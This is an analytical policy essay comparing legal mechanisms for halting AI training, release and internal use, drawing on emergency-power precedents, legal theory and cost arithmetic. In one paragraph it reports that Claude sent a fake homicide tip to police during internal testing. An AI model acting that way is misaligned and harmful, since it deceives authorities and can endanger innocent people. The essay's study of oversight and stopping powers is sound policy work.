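| Case | Who decides? | Which act? | Trigger | Speed | Effect of silence | Review | Others shut out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export letter | Commerce Secretary | Foreigners' access to finished models | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | At once | Ban continues | Courts, untested | No |
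| OpenAI's pauses | The company | Training and testing | Its own judgment | About 2.5 hours in September | Run continues | None outside | No |
| 2008 rescues | Federal Reserve, with the Treasury | Emergency loans | "Unusual and exigent circumstances" | About a day for AIG | Company fails | Courts, years later | No |
| 2014 virus pause | White House and funding agencies | Federally funded experiments | Likely to make certain viruses more dangerous | At once for new grants | Pause continues | Agency exemptions | No |
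| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Training, release, internal use | Imminent catastrophic risk | At once | Order lapses after 45 or 90 days | Court, after a final order | Federal officials, for this risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | Mainly systems in use | Incident outside testing | At once | Order continues | Appeals court, afterwards | No |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Release and internal use; training disputed | Imminent catastrophic risk | After a ruling | Developer continues | Judge rules first | Other federal bodies |
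| Testing bills (S. 2938, S. 5061, AI Safety Board) | Testers with no clear veto | Release | Model's size or abilities | 21 or 45 days, or no deadline | Release usually proceeds | Courts | No |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Not settled | Release | Model judged unsafe | Not settled | Release proceeds | Federal court | Not settled |
| Data-centre moratorium | Congress | Building data centres | Enactment | At once | Moratorium continues | Courts | No |
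| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New department | Training and release | Model's size or traits | Pause, then approval | Developer probably waits | Courts | Unclear |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Mainly sale and use; training disputed | Systemic risk | Usually ten working days' notice | Developer continues | EU court, afterwards | No |
| California, New York, Illinois | Nobody, for training | Reports and safety frameworks | Breach of duty | No stop procedure | Developer continues | State courts | No |
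| South Korea | Science minister | Violations of the act | Breach of duty | Not fixed | Developer continues | Courts | No |
| China's filing rules | Internet regulators | Public services | Influence on public opinion | Before launch | Provider waits | Administrative review | No |
| Clinical hold | FDA division head | Starting or continuing a drug trial | Unreasonable risk, or too little information | By telephone | New trial starts; halted trial stays halted | FDA, then courts | No |
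| Nuclear order | NRC; its chairman in an emergency | Running a plant | Danger to health or safety | At once if necessary | Order continues | Hearing, then courts | Other commissioners, in an emergency |
| Title II | Two boards, Treasury Secretary, judge | Seizing a financial company | Seven findings | 24 hours in court | Seizure proceeds | Judge, on two questions | Bankruptcy courts |

Officials can act quickly under either approach. The FDA and the NRC can act as fast as Commerce did in June because their statutes let them issue an order before the long procedure. Under most of the fast powers, the stop also stays in place if the official does nothing more. Among the emergency bills, only the FRONTIER Act has orders that expire. Clauses giving one official exclusive authority are rare, so in most of these systems a company that satisfies one official can still face action from another.

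### Six grounds of comparison

Improvised authority works best when officials must act quickly and no procedure exists, as with AIG in 2008. It is much worse at ending the measures it starts. The White House announced the 2014 pause on virus research overnight but took more than three years to replace it. A written procedure can also be too slow to use, as in 2023, when bank regulators avoided one that needed a vote of Congress.

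The June order is the obvious example of a mistaken, or at least overbroad, stop. It was meant to keep two models from foreign spies, but it also cut off British users without warning, as Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* notes. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro, in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, that a switch could cause economic harm if officials used it "too aggressively or without clear standards". Written reasons help a company contest a stop, but they don't guarantee that it will be short. Commerce reversed the June order after 18 days, while the gene-therapy holds that the FDA lifted had lasted 6.2 months on average.

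Rules set in advance do worst on **missed dangers**. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes incidents in structured testing, an exclusion that may cover the Hugging Face break-in, and the FRONTIER Act may not cover a first training run until it passes the compute threshold. OpenAI paused in September over a handful of messages to a chatbot, without needing a definition that covered them. But officials cannot improvise a response to something they have not heard about, and rules can require companies to report it. Drug sponsors must report serious side effects within days, while OpenAI had no comparable federal duty in May.

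There is strong evidence that improvised authority allows favouritism. The clearest case is the Pentagon's retaliation against Anthropic, which it labelled a "supply chain risk". Officials had previously used that label only for entities tied to foreign adversaries, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The Center for American Progress imagines a further abuse, in which the White House secretly gives one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refuses the other. A badly drafted statute, such as the Kill Switch Act with its easily met trigger, allows similar abuses.

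The August ruling against the label shows that improvised measures can fail in court, though a full ruling may come late or never. A judge temporarily blocked the label within weeks, but the ruling that it was unlawful took more than five months. The June letter ended without a ruling, and the AIG litigation outlasted the crisis by years. Old statutes can also fail in court. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down a removal rule that it had upheld in 1935.

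**Unforeseen events** are a reason to allow officials discretion. In 2008 the FDIC used an exception meant for single banks to issue a guarantee for the whole industry, which helped reopen the debt markets. AI will produce stranger cases. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had sent a fake homicide tip to the Philadelphia police during internal testing, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). Nobody drafting rules in advance would have listed such an event. But flexibility also lets a government drop safeguards. Rozenshtein recalls that the Biden administration put model weights on the export-control list by regulation and that President Trump rescinded the rule. The next control on a model was imposed by private letter.

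### Rules, standards and the cost of waiting

Legal theory offers a way to decide how much to settle in advance. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Legislators decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Courts decide much of what a standard requires afterwards, when they apply it, as with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. The distinction doesn't depend on complexity, since a rule can be simple and a standard elaborate.

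Rules take more work to write than standards, but less work each time someone has to apply them or predict how they will be applied. Kaplow therefore favours rules for situations that recur often. Detailed rules are worth the effort at the FDA, which reviews applications constantly. An AI authority would rarely issue an emergency order, and trying to work out every possible danger in advance would take a lot of work and probably fail.

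That is an argument for a loose trigger. It is a weak argument against settling the other six questions, because naming an official, a deadline and a court takes almost no effort and is useful in every dispute. The FRONTIER Act roughly follows this division, with a fixed procedure and an open phrase, "imminent catastrophic risk", as the trigger. The June order had neither a tailored procedure nor published criteria.

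Kaplow also points out that a standard becomes more like a rule once someone has applied it and others can rely on the result. They can rely on it only if it is published. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the Secretary publish final orders and report to Congress at least twice a year on every order, hearing and court case. After the June letter, other developers knew that Commerce might act but had little idea what would prompt it to.

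### Can law restrain an emergency?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a law of emergencies. *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) would let the executive act alone for only a week or two, while the legislature considered the matter. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for about two months. The next extension would need 60% of the vote, the one after that 70%, and all later ones 80%, so a smaller minority could end the emergency the longer it lasted.

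American law contains a much weaker version. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president continues it, which takes only a notice. According to notes in the U.S. Code, President Trump continued his 2019 emergency at the Mexican border in 2020 and again in January 2021, days before his successor ended it. Congress had voted twice in 2019 to end it, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. President Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran has lasted more than 45 years.

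The FRONTIER Act's 90-day renewals share this weakness, because the Secretary who issued the order also renews it. They are a somewhat stronger check than a presidential notice, since each renewal needs a new finding that a court can review. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress might be able to override an order. A president could veto the override too, because under *INS v. Chadha* (1983) Congress can normally overturn an official's decision only by passing a law. Ackerman's design avoids this problem by ending the emergency unless Congress votes to continue it. Its drawback for AI is that several hundred politicians would have to vote on one company's training run, relying partly on classified evidence.

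The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think such schemes misunderstand emergencies. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007) and *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that legislators do not foresee real crises, so precise statutes fit badly and officials evade them, while vague ones constrain nobody. Judges and legislators lack the executive's information and speed, so they defer to it in a crisis. In their view, the restraints on a president are political: elections, public opinion and the need to be believed. A president who wants trust may accept limits voluntarily, for example by appointing opponents to important posts.

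The 2023 bank rescue supports Posner and Vermeule's account of evasion. The June order partly supports it too, since Commerce withdrew the order without a court ruling, after security experts and members of both parties objected. But they could object only because Anthropic had made the order public. The White House's testing framework remained secret, and voters cannot punish a decision they never learn about. Posner and Vermeule's political check therefore needs at least one kind of rule, a duty to disclose. Ackerman agrees with them that the executive must move first, but they disagree about whether law can make it stop.

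### Who, if anyone

Klaassen and Frazier argued in October 2026 that lawmakers had responded to public alarm about AI with kill switches, but had left it "dangerously unclear" who activates them, what they shut off and when that is justified. Alarm had grown after the summer's incidents. In a poll they cite, six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused.

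Their criticism also applies to statutes. The House bills clearly state who has the authority, but they are less clear about what an order can cover. The Kill Switch Act gives an open-ended list of actions, and readers of Anthropic's draft disagree about whether it covers training. The terms "imminent" and "loss of control" leave most of the argument about when a stop is justified until an emergency occurs.

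Whether anyone should hold an AI kill switch is also a serious question. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told FOX 13 Seattle that the companies should hold the switch, not any government. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that a government switch was more likely to be misused than to stop an intrusion. He also feared "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the legal minimum instead of competing to exceed it.

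The June order supports Thierer's first point. His second assumes that companies now compete on safety, and OpenAI's record before July is poor evidence for that. Kennedy's answer leaves the decision with the companies, which lose the most by stopping. Still, the companies will always be the first in a position to halt training, so the practical question is who may overrule them when they don't.

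Other countries have a narrower choice. Hale (2026), in *'You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences'*, reports that in September the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch. The objection in the headline is that a British switch would do little about systems built in the United States. In June, an American official had shown that he could turn those systems off for British users.

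### When a stop pays for itself

Suppose a stop costs $10 million a day, a round figure for idle chips and lost revenue, and lasts 45 days. It costs $450 million. If it fully averts a possible harm, it pays when

chance of harm > cost of the stop ÷ size of the harm

For a $1 billion harm, the chance must exceed 45%. For a $20 billion harm, 2.25% is enough. The length of the stop changes these figures considerably:

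| Length | Comparable case | Cost | Break-even, $1 billion harm | Break-even, $20 billion harm |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 days | A short order pending a court ruling | $100 million | 10% | 0.5% |
| 18 days | The June order | $180 million | 18% | 0.9% |
| 45 days | A FRONTIER Act provisional order | $450 million | 45% | 2.25% |
| 132 days | The same, then a 90-day final order from day 42 | $1.32 billion | Never | 6.6% |
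| 1,159 days | The 2014–17 virus pause | $11.59 billion | Never | 58% |

Officials will also make mistakes. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 training runs, ten would cause a disaster. A warning system catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, or about 50, so only 14% of the flagged runs are dangerous. Stopping all the flagged runs for 45 days is well worth the expense if each disaster would cost $20 billion, but not if each would cost $1 billion. If the system wrongly flagged half of the harmless runs, only 1.6% of the flagged runs would be dangerous, and stopping them all would cost more than it saved even at $20 billion per disaster.

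A late order has a similar effect. If half of the expected harm happens before the order arrives, the 45-day thresholds double, to 90% and 4.5%. A stop also prevents no harm if it only postpones a disaster, so it matters that the order specifies what the developer must repair.

These calculations are useful for testing a statute's wording, even though nobody knows the real probabilities and some people would refuse to put a price on the worst outcomes. A 3% chance of a $20 billion disaster justifies a 45-day stop, but a Secretary might struggle to convince a court that a 3% chance is "imminent". The FRONTIER Act requires private verifiers to weigh a model's benefits against the probability and size of the catastrophe, but its emergency section has no such requirement.

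### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

One traditional answer to favouritism is an independent commission whose members the president cannot dismiss without a good reason. The Supreme Court largely ruled out that option on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter* it held, by six votes to three, that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, overruling the 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the reasoning probably extends to any commission that enforces a law against private parties. That would include a commission that ordered a company to stop training.

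The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote both opinions, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. In *Cook*, he relied on the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency could hardly claim. The removal clause for NRC commissioners is much like the one the court struck down, and Trump had already dismissed one commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

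Congress can still require Senate confirmation, a quorum or a supermajority vote. The Congressional Research Service warns that such requirements may leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all. For example, when Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board lost its quorum and could not decide cases. A president who wanted to protect a favoured AI company could disable an agency's power to halt training in the same way.

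Title II requires two-thirds of the members "then serving". If an AI board had the same rule, a president could dismiss the dissenters and win the vote among those left. Requiring two-thirds of all seats would prevent this, but would make the board easier to paralyse.

Presidential control is defensible because voters can identify the person responsible, and because the five NRC commissioners' handling of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 suggests that committees manage emergencies poorly. The Supreme Court has also never questioned general procedural duties, such as giving reasons or holding a hearing. A statute can therefore still require a removable official to explain an order, even if it cannot protect that official from dismissal for refusing to sign one.

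### One official, several keys or a judge

A single official can act fastest and is easiest to hold responsible, but one error by that person, or one telephone call from the White House, is enough to cause a wrongful order. Either may also prevent a necessary order, which gets less attention because nothing visible happens.

**Requiring several approvals**, as Title II does, forces an official to persuade others. The 2023 rescue showed that two boards and a cabinet secretary can decide over a weekend. But after *Slaughter*, three approvals from people the president can dismiss may amount to one. Title II still has an independent second approval because the Fed's governors keep their protection from dismissal. Giving them a vote on AI training would make the decision more independent, but their expertise is in banking.

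Requiring a judge's approval first is now the most secure but slowest form of independence. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator who found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to tell Commerce. Commerce would then have to prepare a case and win it.

Suppose that, in the 1,000 imaginary runs, a judge rejects half of the 50 false alarms, but four of the eight disasters happen before the ruling. The judge saves about $11 billion by preventing unnecessary stops. The four disasters cost $4 billion if each does $1 billion of damage, and $80 billion if each does $20 billion. People should therefore want the official to act before the judge if they expect catastrophes rather than moderate accidents.

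Anthropic's June framework combines a short order from an official with a subsequent ruling by a judge, an approach that has smaller downsides under either assumption. The judge may have to rule on thin evidence, however, or the official may keep issuing new orders. The FRONTIER Act addresses the second risk by barring another provisional order unless the facts are materially different.

### Precedents for training and for release

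The clinical hold is the best model for halting AI training, because the FDA can impose one when it knows too little to assess the risks. Orders like the NRC's would suit a training run already under way if AI developers held licences, and Title II offers a timetable for a long halt. The pause on virus research also dealt with risks that were hard to predict, but it depended on federal grants.

Other precedents can be used only to control release, because they require a finished product or a customer whose access can be cut off. These include drug marketing approval, China's filings, Europe's powers to withdraw and recall, and Warner's 21-day access period. The June letter is also in this group, although it might also apply to foreign staff or the export of half-trained weights.

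Internal use of a model falls between training and release. Officials can test the model, as they can before a release, but they may not know it exists, as with a training run. A law based only on product regulation will not cover internal use, where several of the 2026 incidents began.
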